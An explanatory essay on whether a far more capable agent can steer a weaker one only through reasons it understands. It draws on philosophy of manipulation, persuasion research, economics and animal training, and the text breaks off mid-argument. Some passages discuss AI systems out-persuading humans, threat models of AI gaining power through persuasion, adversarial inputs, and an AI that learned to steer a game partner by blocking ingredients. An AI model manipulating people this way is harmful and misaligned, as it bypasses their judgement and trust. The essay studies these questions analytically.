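# Can a much more capable agent steer a less capable one only through reasons the latter can grasp?

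## What it means to steer an agent through its reasoning or around it

People, animals, organisations and machines all influence what others believe and do, and the parties are seldom equally capable. A parent reasons better than a small child, a physician knows more than a patient, and AI systems now outperform most people at a growing number of intellectual tasks. A far more capable party may have to use reasons that the other can understand, in which case the weaker party's understanding limits what the stronger can do. Or it may be able to get what it wants in ways that require no understanding. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in terms of persuasion, manipulation and autonomy. Economists, computer scientists and students of animal behaviour have each encountered a version of the problem, and AI safety researchers have recently run experiments on it.

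A physician wants a patient to start a drug that the patient would rather avoid. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King used such a case in their 1986 book on informed consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells it. The physician can argue for the drug by explaining what it does, what the trials found and what will probably happen without it. She can mention only the trials that went well. She can ask the patient to trust her because of her training and her record with similar patients. She can let it show that a refusal will upset her. In the 1986 case, the patient then agrees, still unconvinced that the drug is the best course, because agreeing seems likely to lead to a better relationship with the doctor. She can offer something in return, such as a lower fee. She can threaten to stop treating the patient, or she can have staff hold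 the patient down and inject the drug.

All of these routes get the drug into the patient's body, but they differ in what must first happen in the patient's mind.

To steer an agent is to intentionally change what it believes, chooses or wants, in a direction the influencer has picked. The definition is morally neutral, so it applies to a good doctor as well as a swindler. It covers the threat but not the injection, which changes what happens to the patient without changing what the patient believes, chooses or wants. "Intentionally" has to be read in a weak sense, because some influencers are machines. A digital platform, for example, may try many versions of a notification and keep whichever gets the most clicks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether such an algorithm can manipulate anyone, since it lacks the intentions a human would have.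 It still counts as steering under this definition because it selects messages for their effect on people.

The capability gap is the difference between the two agents in reasoning ability, knowledge or speed. Researchers measure it roughly, by comparing the agents' scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or, in chess and similar games, their ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half, so a lead of 400 points means about 0.91. Experimenters can also create a gap by giving one side a document that the other cannot read. These methods capture different kinds of gap. A rating predicts how often one side will win, but not whether the loser could have followed the winner's plan with a little explanation. A judge who lacks a document may reason just as well as the agent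 who has it, in which case sharing the document closes the gap. The physician's lead is also mostly in knowledge, but that knowledge takes longer to pass on.

People can grasp a reason to different degrees. A patient who is a pharmacologist can follow the whole argument for taking a prescribed drug. Another patient cannot, but can check parts of it, such as whether the trial exists and whether the dose matches the leaflet. A third can see only grounds for trusting the doctor, who has a licence and earns no commission from the manufacturer. If grasping a reason means following the whole argument, then experts steer laypeople without graspable reasons every day, which largely settles the question. If grounds for trust are enough, then almost any advice from a credible source counts as steering through graspable reasons, even when the advice is bad and the source has something to gain.

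### Fact, concept and ethics

Whether a stronger agent can steer a weaker one "only through reasons the latter can grasp" is really three questions. The factual question is whether, and how far, steering works without such reasons. The conceptual question is whether, when it does work, the stronger agent has given the weaker one a reason or merely caused a change. The ethical question is whether anyone may steer another agent this way.

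Whether steering works, whether it gives the agent a good reason, and whether it is right are separate questions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator named Irving manipulates a captured terrorist, Tonya, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Suppose he does it by stoking a fear he knows is groundless. Nobody would say that Irving gave Tonya a good reason, but the steering worked, and most people would still think he did the right thing. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, and Shlomo Cohen has argued that it is not even typically bad.

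The main questions here are factual and conceptual: whether a more capable agent can steer a less capable one only through reasons the latter can grasp, and what it means to do so. They are easy to confuse with the ethical question, because one can slip from thinking that people should be reasoned with to thinking that there is no other way to influence them. Ethics still comes up often, because many ordinary words for influence carry moral judgments.

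### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can think about and evaluate. It defines coercion as constraining a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, so the target must be able to reject a bad argument.

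Coercion is hard to classify as steering an agent through its reasoning or around it. A doctor who says "Take this or find another doctor" gives the patient a reason they can grasp without knowing any pharmacology. The threat works because the patient understands it and responds sensibly. A bribe works in the same way. An agent that could steer only through graspable reasons could therefore still threaten and bribe, so this limit would protect the weaker party less than one might hope.

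Manipulation is harder to define. Most writers use the word for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, but they disagree beyond that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, though the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice. This definition fits poorly when one agent is much more capable than the other. A patient who trusts a good doctor does not fully understand the pharmacology, yet presumably nobody wants to call the doctor's advice manipulation. The test must be whether the patient understands how the doctor is influencing her. But a patient who cannot judge the evidence often cannot judge whether the doctor has presented it fairly.

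Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They applied this definition in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They could count the manipulative cues in an AI system's messages and measure whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour afterwards. They call this outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative cues may both have contributed to any change.

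### Influence that skips deliberation

It is natural to say that manipulation bypasses an agent's reason, meaning that it influences the agent by a route other than the agent's own weighing of considerations. Taken strictly, this covers only techniques that produce behaviour with no input from deliberation. The standard examples are hypnosis, subliminal messages (words or images shown too briefly to notice) and conditioning, which trains a response through repeated pairing or reward. If flashing "Drink Coke" on a screen could make an audience buy Coke, that would be a very clear case of manipulation.

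As a definition of manipulation, though, the strict version excludes nearly everything people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya after his arguments have failed. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of the option he prefers, make her feel guilty, nag, play on a fear, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. None of these completely bypasses her deliberation, since even when she is guilty or frightened she is still making up her mind, though under worse conditions.

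The stock examples are also much weaker in life than in films. *Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 49 per cent of students said they were wary of hypnosis because it means giving up free will to the hypnotist. Experiments give that fear little support. Researchers have given people the same suggestions with and without a hypnotic induction, the procedure that supposedly brings on a trance. Where the induction makes a difference, it typically adds one and a half to two responses on a scale of twelve, and two studies found no advantage. Hypnotised people can also resist and even oppose suggestions (Medical Xpress, 2023). Words can evidently alter what some people experience, but this is far from giving the speaker control over them. In one experiment that Lynn and colleagues describe, highly suggestible people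 saw colour in a grey pattern, with or without an induction, and their brain activity indicated that they were perceiving it and not just imagining it.

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing subliminal messages had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola, but he later admitted to fabricating the data. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, recount the episode and cite a meta-analysis that puts the average effect of subliminal persuasion at a correlation of about 0.06, which is less than half of one per cent of the variation in people's choices. Their own experiment found a larger effect. They flashed either "Red Bull" or the scrambled "Lde Ublr" for 33 milliseconds in each of 30 trials, then asked participants how likely they would be to order a Red Bull if they had to stay up late. The final sample had 140 people. On a seven-point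 scale, those shown the real name averaged 3.41 and those shown the scrambled one averaged 2.57. The effect was larger in people with a taste for novelty and risk, and absent in people with little of it.

The study measured stated intentions rather than purchases, and it ran online, where the researchers could not control the timing exactly or rule out that some participants half-noticed the word. Still, the result fits earlier work in which a subliminal brand name influenced people only when they were already thirsty. The flashes seem to push people towards something they were already inclined to want. These findings don't set a limit on what a far more capable influencer might do, but they make hypnosis and Vicary's popcorn claim poor evidence that reason is easy to bypass. The evidence for conditioning is stronger, as animal training shows.

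### Influence that stays hidden

Counting every non-rational influence as a bypass would loosen the strict version too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and a good suit at a job interview is hardly evidence of what its wearer is like on other days, yet few people would call either manipulation.

A more promising idea is that manipulation escapes the target's notice. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. Influence is hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Lies and some accurate statements both fit this definition. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive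 an operation, when saying that 10 per cent die would be just as true but, on some evidence, less likely to win consent.

The fact that every description has some slant does not by itself excuse the surgeon for choosing a slant for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger on the way to a job interview is bound to bump into someone, but that does not excuse him if he uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out through the closing doors.

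Whether an influence is hidden depends partly on who is looking. A pharmacologist would immediately notice a one-sided choice of trials that most patients would never detect. As the capability gap widens, the weaker agent can detect less of what the stronger one does, even if the stronger one doesn't try to hide anything. It is unclear whether Susser and colleagues would count such cases, since they require the influencer to act covertly on purpose.

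The main problem with their account is that a lot of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, supports this objection with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. Janice may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases of open guilt-tripping, the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That seems wrong about Janice's father, who believes she ought to feel guilty and has no obvious reason to hide his strategy.

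Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim's luck. If a customer happens to see through a car salesman's appeal to pride, the account implies that the salesman did not manipulate him, even though the salesman's behavior was the same either way. This objection seems less damaging, because persuasion also depends on its target, and Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed.

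They are also right that people who know someone is trying to influence them can weigh that fact along with everything else. Janice weighs her father's fear and her own guilt, perhaps too heavily. Most people would say her father has manipulated her, but he has not bypassed her reasoning. So evidence that a stronger agent can manipulate a weaker one does not by itself show that it can bypass the weaker one's reasoning.

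Klenk proposes dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden and defining it as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person whatever reasons there are. This definition covers the nagging teenager and Janice's father. The version in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* also covers a politician who wins votes with good arguments about the environment, which she does not care about. It also covers parents who coax or trick a small child into a coat because the child does not yet grasp the reasons for wearing one. Klenk suspects that manipulation of this kind is often permissible. The parents care whether the child has good reason to wear the coat, but they have given up on getting the reason across. An adviser whose argument is too long for any adult to follow might be tempted to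 do the same.

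## The case that a weaker mind's understanding limits influence over it

Giving up on getting a reason across helps the adviser only if some other method works, and several writers doubt that any works well enough to matter. They think a persuader can move a listener only through what the listener already believes, wants and can follow. They accept that people fall for lies and flattery, but argue that extra intelligence soon adds hardly anything to what a persuader can get out of the same listener. Their arguments have quite different starting points, and one could fail without the others failing.

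### Unpredictable systems and diminishing returns

The broadest argument comes from two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI systems will far surpass people in many fields, but doubt that this superiority would extend to long-range strategy, meaning plans that unfold over years among many other agents. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished, but they cannot confidently judge a strategy for a company or a country until somebody has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a large advantage in work that can be judged on completion and a slight one in strategy, so an AI engineer would be worth far more than an AI chief executive. A scheming AI system would also face people with powerful AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap.

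Their reason is that foresight runs out. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the larger the error, until the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb that needs little skill. (They wrote in the days of GPT-3, when training by trial and reward had worked mainly in games. That has changed, but the argument from prediction doesn't depend on it.)

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about ten days the big atmospheric simulations do worse than a guess from historical climate records. If the initial error is *δ* and it grows as *δe*^(*λt*), a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *Δ*, at time (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*). This time grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurement. If the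 error doubles every day, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can see only about ten days further. Greater intelligence can't remove the problem, because quantum physics guarantees some initial error.

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain could limit how much a manipulator can control people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If some human behaviour is unpredictable in the same way, a manipulator who cannot foresee how someone will respond has less control over that person. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain as a whole is chaotic.

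Even if people's behavior is hard to predict far ahead, a manipulator seldom needs a long forecast. A persuader in conversation hears each reply and adjusts. Predicting averages may also be enough, as it is for a casino, which makes money without being able to predict any single spin. So unpredictability is a serious obstacle to a plan fixed years ahead, but a much smaller one to steering someone a little at a time.

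Barak and Edelman also offer some data, taken from a study that matched Swedish men's occupations with their scores on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
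| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. The average head of a large Swedish company is well below that, and scores lower than the average doctor while earning three times as much. Given how much companies pay their bosses, Barak and Edelman doubt that they would do better with cleverer ones and haven't noticed.

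The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise steadily with company size, so the same table could be used to argue that intelligence matters a great deal in leadership. Boards also look for several qualities at once, and people who are good in several ways are rarely extreme in any one. One reader of the essay questioned the division of jobs by time horizon, since mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades while many companies plan for the next quarter. Above all, the scores describe differences among humans, so we can infer little from them about an agent far outside the human range.

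None of this directly addresses persuasion. Barak and Edelman say only that they are sceptical of "social manipulation", and give as their reason how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. The claim that persuasion has a limit therefore needs a separate argument.

### The narrow channel

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not compose "10 words that will make me kill myself", because words don't work that way. A speaker can use words to inform, remind, promise, frighten or flatter, but the listener's response comes from beliefs and desires that are mostly there already. A persuader who has only words, however brilliant, is therefore limited to the effects words can have on that particular listener.

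In a 2026 essay on an internet forum, another sceptic compared such a persuader to a chess engine that has to play with half its pieces. The engine calculates as well as ever, but it will lose to a mediocre human because it has too few moves available. The comparison holds only if the handicap is large, because strong players often give weaker ones a piece and still win.

The same writer ranks persuaders by level. The lowest is the subhuman persuader, who can explain a well-supported idea but would make a poor salesman. The second is the ordinary human, such as the best salesman at a local car dealership. The third is the charismatic leader, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would never have chosen. The fourth is as persuasive as those leaders, but can also speak to a great many people at once and fit the case to each of them. The fifth has true hypnotic power and would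 get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. The highest has total control of behaviour, and can make someone's arm move an inch to the left with a burst of noise.

The writer would be surprised if a more capable agent could gain more influence than a charismatic leader who spoke in many voices and tailored the message to each listener. Total control would require finding the exact brain state that produces an action, then inducing it through the eyes and ears alone. Conversation may not reveal enough about a brain for that. Two computers can show identical screens while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to make the cells sensitive to light and shine it on the exposed brain. A seizure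 is also a crude effect compared with crossing a room to pick something up. Hypnotic control seems unlikely too, since even real hypnosis needs a willing subject. A salesman may be able to sell a car to somebody who wants one, but that doesn't mean a little more skill would let him sell one to somebody who doesn't.

Much persuasion also involves offering something in return. An employer can offer money and a friend can offer company, but intelligence alone gives a persuader nothing to trade.

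The best evidence against this view comes from AI systems. Researchers can build inputs that look harmless to a person but make a model produce an output they have chosen. Human brains might have similar weak points. But researchers find these inputs by studying a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody has a comparable readout of a person's brain.

The argument seems sound against total control, but Caplan's example makes it look stronger than it is. He chose a very short message and an extreme response. The fact that ten words cannot kill him tells us little about how a thousand conversations could affect his politics or savings. The limit in the forum essay is also high enough to allow for a persuader as gifted as the great demagogues who speaks privately to millions of people and adapts to each.

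### Vigilant listeners

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard them against misinformation from others. A speaker can gain from a false message if it has the intended effect on the hearer, but the hearer normally gains only if the message is true and relevant. If hearers believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Yet people constantly rely on what others tell them, so they must be reasonably good at judging whom and what to believe. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching the others to some degree.

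Some of this vigilance is about the speaker's competence and honesty. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who mean well and who have been right before. The rest is about the message: listeners have to recall related beliefs to understand a remark anyway, so they tend to notice contradictions. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. Andy knows that medical training takes many years, so he has to doubt either Lucy or his belief about Gil's job.

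A speaker who meets this kind of resistance can offer an argument. She finds premises that the listener accepts, or will take on trust, and shows that it would be incoherent to accept them and reject her conclusion. Vigilance would then limit her influence, because the argument persuades the listener only as far as he can see that the conclusion follows. If he can't see that, he has to rely on his trust in her, and if he doesn't trust her either, she won't persuade him.

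Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, has taken the idea furthest, in his book *Not Born Yesterday* and in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks our ancestors probably started out closed to each other and opened up as they became vigilant, rather than starting out gullible and slowly learning suspicion in an arms race. Chimpanzees, he points out, generally pay no attention when a human points to show them where something is. If so, people whose defences stop working should go back to ignoring what they hear. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that if fakes became undetectable and no trusted institution was left to vouch for anything, people would stop paying attention and keep the views they had. A persuader whose arguments nobody could check would then have little influence.

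Experiments support part of this. People who have confidently given the wrong answer to a trick problem in logic or mathematics change their minds quite easily when somebody shows them a good argument for the right one. Psychologists have also found that people did not automatically accept statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". An earlier experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had seemed to show that belief is automatic, because people who were distracted just as they learned that a statement such as "A Monishna is a star" was false tended to remember it as true. But they had no reason to care what a Monishna was.

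People are much worse at judging honesty. Sperber and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that it is hard to spot liars from their behaviour, even for trained observers and even when the liars are three years old. People also form a view of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and looking for longer changes it little. This is a problem for the claim that a weaker mind's understanding limits influence over it, because the wider the capability gap, the more the listener has to rely on judging the speaker, which people do badly.

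### What listening costs

*Modes of Communication*, a 2004 paper by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2005, gives a formal model of how understanding depends on the listener. A sender puts effort *x* into explaining a proposal and a receiver puts effort *y* into following it, with both efforts between 0 and 1. The probability that the receiver understands is *p* = *xy*, so it can never exceed *y*, however well the sender explains.

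The receiver chooses *y* to maximize his expected payoff. Suppose the proposal is worth 1 to him if it suits him and −1 if it doesn't, he puts the chance that it suits him at *α*, and attention lowers his payoff by *y*²/2, a simplification of the paper's more general function. If he is too doubtful to agree without understanding, he will act only when he has understood the proposal and found that it suits him. His expected payoff is then *αxy* − *y*²/2, which is highest when *y* = *αx*.

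Now let *α* be 0.2 and suppose the sender explains perfectly, so that *x* = 1. The receiver sets his attention at 0.2, understands with probability 0.2, and adopts the proposal with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a sender half as clear, the probability of adoption would be 0.01. Even a more intelligent sender could not raise it above 0.04 while the receiver remains this doubtful. If even a first glance takes him some effort, he may not listen at all.

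If *α* rises to 0.6, however, the receiver gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by agreeing blindly, so he agrees unless somebody gives him a reason not to. An explanation could only put him off, so the sender stops explaining, he stops listening, and the proposal goes through every time. Dewatripont and Tirole describe such a receiver as a rubber stamp. The sender can also work on his trust directly by presenting what they call cues, which are facts about her expertise or integrity. If the cues are good enough, they replace the explanation.

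A weaker mind's understanding does limit influence over it when it can't carry out a decision without understanding it. A chess pupil who hasn't absorbed a lesson can't use it, however much he trusts his teacher. But when a decision takes only a signature, a purchase or a vote, a person's grasp of the argument mainly limits the influence of people he distrusts.

### New speakers, many attempts and past leaders

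Vigilance evolved among people who mostly dealt with each other face to face, and it may not protect them from very different speakers. Sperber and colleagues come close to conceding this, since they think vigilance works poorly on ideas that spread through whole populations, where reputations can grow far beyond what anyone has checked. When a revered teacher says something that clashes with what a follower believes, the follower often decides that the words must have a deeper meaning and relies on the teacher to supply it. The follower then accepts a statement he knows he only half understands, which is a counterexample to the view that people can be influenced only by what they understand.

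Mercier accepts that modern conditions differ from ancestral ones but thinks the damage is modest. He compares information to food, saying that although cheap calories surround us, even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about ten per cent. This is less comforting than he intends, because a small daily surplus is how people become obese. An adviser who talks to someone every day could have a similar cumulative effect.

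He puts more weight on the difficulty of getting people's attention. An AI system might write a more persuasive book than any human author, but hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He grants that a brilliant philosopher could win over many more readers by talking to each of them individually, but he couldn't see how to do that on a large scale. That obstacle has since shrunk, because people now choose to talk to AI systems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans did, so any ceiling on persuasion is above the level of human experts.

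A persuader may also not need to convince any particular person. If only one listener in a thousand would agree to a request, a persuader who puts it to 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one who says yes. The ceiling applies to each listener separately, so it offers little protection when anyone's agreement is enough. It matters much more when the persuader has to convince one specific official, or most of an electorate.

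Trying out many messages on the same sort of listener is less powerful. If the persuasiveness of messages follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical one, and the best of ten thousand only about 3.9. The persuader also needs people to read the drafts to learn which ones work, as Mercier points out. Listeners also warn each other, so a trick that works on the first few thousand people may soon be widely known.

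The most troubling reply to the sceptics may be a historical one, which accepts nearly everything they say. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained control of entire states through speeches, promises, threats and organisation, all of which their followers could understand. If ordinary persuasion can achieve that, an agent would need only a modest advantage over other persuaders, or perhaps none, to become very powerful, even if it could never be much more persuasive than the most charismatic humans.

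One answer is that these men owed more to their circumstances than to their eloquence. Lenin had little success for years until a war gave him an opportunity. Other would-be leaders with similar gifts have failed, and nobody knows how to produce the right crisis on demand. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian imperial family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and when others at court saw his influence, they killed him. But luck doesn't fully explain these leaders' success, because most of them wanted power unusually badly and kept trying until an opportunity came, which any patient agent could do.

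Mercier looked into the Nazi case because critics kept raising it, and concluded that propaganda and Hitler's speeches had not won over most people (Harkness 2020). That may well be right, and it supports the claim that listeners are hard to fool, but it does not make them any safer. Hitler's party never won a majority in a free election, yet he took power with the support of a large minority and the cooperation of a few well-placed politicians. After that, he could use force on the Germans he had failed to persuade.

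## The case that understanding can be bypassed, and what the direction of animals shows

People who think a capable agent could bypass a weaker one's understanding often reason from the way humans direct animals. A shepherd can send a sheepdog round a flock without forcing the dog to go or explaining why the sheep are kept. Humans also direct horses and cattle, and none of these animals understand the purpose of most of what they are directed to do. A machine as far ahead of humans as humans are of dogs might direct humans in much the same way.

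Sceptics such as Barak and Edelman draw the opposite lesson from dogs. They take a dog's refusal to give up its bone, like a child's refusal to give up a toy, as a sign that extra intelligence quickly stops helping.

### The dog, the bone and the rock

One reader of their essay replied that people get dogs to do all sorts of things through years of training. An owner can teach a dog to let go of a bone on command, even though she can't argue it into doing so. She gives it something dull to hold, offers a piece of meat, and says "drop" as its jaws open. She repeats this with more and more desirable objects until the dog obeys without the meat. She may want it to drop cooked bones because they splinter and can injure its gut, but the training works without the dog ever learning this.

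The same reader doubted that anyone tries very hard to win the contest over the bone. An owner does not test thousands of approaches and keep the best, as a company might with its advertisements. People also rule out some quick methods because they are cruel. A parent could probably part a small child from a toy in seconds by describing the monsters inside it. But the story works only if the child understands the false reason it gives, so it does not bypass the child's understanding.

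The reader also suggested trying to argue with a rock. The gap in intelligence is larger between a person and a rock than between a person and a dog, yet the argument would still fail. An argument needs something to act on, such as beliefs it can contradict and wants it can appeal to, and a rock has none. The argument over the bone may therefore have failed because a dog has few such beliefs and wants, rather than because intelligence adds little to persuasion. If so, humans could be easier to argue into things than dogs are, because they have more beliefs and wants for an argument to act on.

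That seems right, but complexity also provides defences. A person, unlike a dog, can ask who profits if she gives something up. The rock example shows that an agent needs some complexity before argument can affect it at all, but not whether more complexity makes the agent easier or harder to steer.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Much animal training relies on shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that comes progressively closer to what the trainer wants. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to shut a cupboard door with its nose. She starts by making a clicking sound and immediately giving the dog food, until it looks for food whenever it hears a click. Then she clicks when it happens to glance at the door. Once it glances often, she clicks only when it walks up to the door, then only when its nose touches the door, then only when the door moves, and finally only when the door shuts. If the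 dog loses interest at any stage, she goes back to an easier one. When it shuts the door reliably, she starts saying a word just before it pushes, and after enough repetitions the word alone will get the dog to shut the door.

Training in stages greatly reduces the wait. Suppose an untrained dog would shut the door by chance once in 10,000 actions. A trainer who rewarded only the finished act would wait 10,000 actions on average before giving the first reward. Now suppose she uses five stages, and the dog performs each by chance about once in 6.3 actions after learning the one before. The five chances still multiply to about 1 in 10,000, but she waits only about 32 actions in total for the five first successes. She also needs some repetitions for the dog to learn each stage.

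The dog must connect what it has just done with the food that follows. It doesn't need to know what a cupboard is, that the trainer has a goal, or that one stage leads to another. Only the trainer knows the plan, and the dog is trying to get food at every stage.

Trainers can get animals to do things they could not have worked out for themselves. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reviews research on how dogs think and compares them with other species. Dogs generally show little insight into physical problems. Most cannot tell at first where a tube will deliver a falling object, or which of two crossed strings leads to a treat, but people can train them to do many such tasks. Goats have learned to open a two-step puzzle box, and pigeons have learned to use a box to get to something they could not otherwise reach. In both cases the experimenters saw learning without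 insight.

### Signals an animal can read

A person can direct an animal far more quickly with a human signal it already responds to than by shaping. Researchers have studied pointing most. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and points to it. In a harder version, the experimenter keeps the hand more than 50 centimetres from the container and lowers it before the animal may choose. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts that dogs do better at this than chimpanzees and already outperform wolves at three months of age. Puppies can follow a pointing hand at six weeks, according to *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, and dogs will follow a stranger's signals or even an artificial hand.

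The result does not depend on food. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, tested 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees. The experimenter pointed to the object she wanted from a pair that the animal could reach and she could not. The dogs used the gesture, but the chimpanzees did not.

To follow a person's pointing gesture, a dog must connect the gesture with the object. It does not need to know how the person learned where the food was or why she wants one toy rather than another. It also does not need to check whether she is honest, and she usually is, both in experiments and at home.

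The chimpanzees' failure suggests that the size of the gap in ability does not by itself decide how easily one agent can direct another. Chimpanzees use tools in the wild, keep track of hidden objects better than dogs do, and routinely follow a human's gaze. They are closer to humans in ability than dogs are, but this cannot fully explain their failure, since wolves also do worse than dogs. How far a person can direct an animal by gesture seems to depend heavily on whether the animal looks to people for guidance.

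Researchers at first thought that dogs might be a special case, with unusual social skills gained through domestication. Some later work supports a role for domestication. *Man's Underground Best Friend* reports dog-like social skills in domestic ferrets but not in their wild relatives. But *Goats Follow Human Pointing Gestures in an Object Choice Task* reports that goats, which people have not bred for companionship, can also follow pointing, and notes that some undomesticated species can use pointing too. Lea and Osthaus compared dogs with other carnivores, other social hunters and other domestic animals, and concluded that dogs' abilities did not look exceptional. *Nay to Prey* counts thirteen abilities that horses and dogs share in their dealings with people, although few researchers have looked for these abilities in sheep, pigs or cattle.

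This helps the analogy a little, because it suggests that dogs are a well-studied example of what people can do with many social animals. If dogs were uniquely suited to human direction, we could learn hardly anything about other minds from their obedience.

### Food, fences and breeding

A farmer can move cattle by opening one gate and closing another. The cattle only need to notice where they can walk and where there is hay. This takes even less understanding than following a pointing hand, because the farmer doesn't have to communicate anything.

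People arrange each other's surroundings too. Behavioural economists call a change in how a choice is presented a "nudge" if it shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), automatically enrolling new employees in American retirement plans, while leaving them free to opt out, raised participation from 49 to 86 per cent. Most nudges are much weaker. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. Automatic enrolment probably works so well because it takes effect when people do nothing, so even someone who never reads the form ends up with a pension.

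Skill at reasoning may not protect an agent much from steering that bypasses its understanding. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites recent experiments in which AI agents built on language models were more susceptible than humans to nudges designed for humans.

A machine can also learn to steer others through where it positions itself, as a farmer does with animals. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes an AI system that played a cooperative cooking game after studying recordings of human players. In a version with a bonus for tomatoes, it learned to keep blocking the onions until its partner left them alone. The partner only had to notice that the onions were hard to reach.

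Selective breeding does not require the animal to understand anything. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, in *The Shepherd Test*, describe how people bred dogs, sheep and horses for the traits they needed, and how they still control where animals live, whether they reproduce and when they die. Breeding is not strictly steering, since it changes which animals exist and not what any existing animal believes, chooses or wants, but it makes steering easier. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* suggests that thousands of years of breeding for work with humans gave dogs a special sensitivity to human gestures and speech, which each dog's own experience then builds on. A modern trainer benefits from this history before she begins training.

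People did not plan all of domestication, either. Lea and Osthaus note that many researchers think it began with animals scavenging around human settlements. If so, some of the dog's tolerance of people came from wolves finding a new source of food, and human cleverness contributed little.

### Testing the analogy

The argument from animals to people can be set out in four steps:

1. People get animals to do many things without giving them reasons that they can grasp.
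2. People can do this because they are so much more capable than the animals.
3. A far more capable agent would have the same kind of advantage over people.
4. Therefore such an agent could get people to do many things without giving them reasons that they can grasp.

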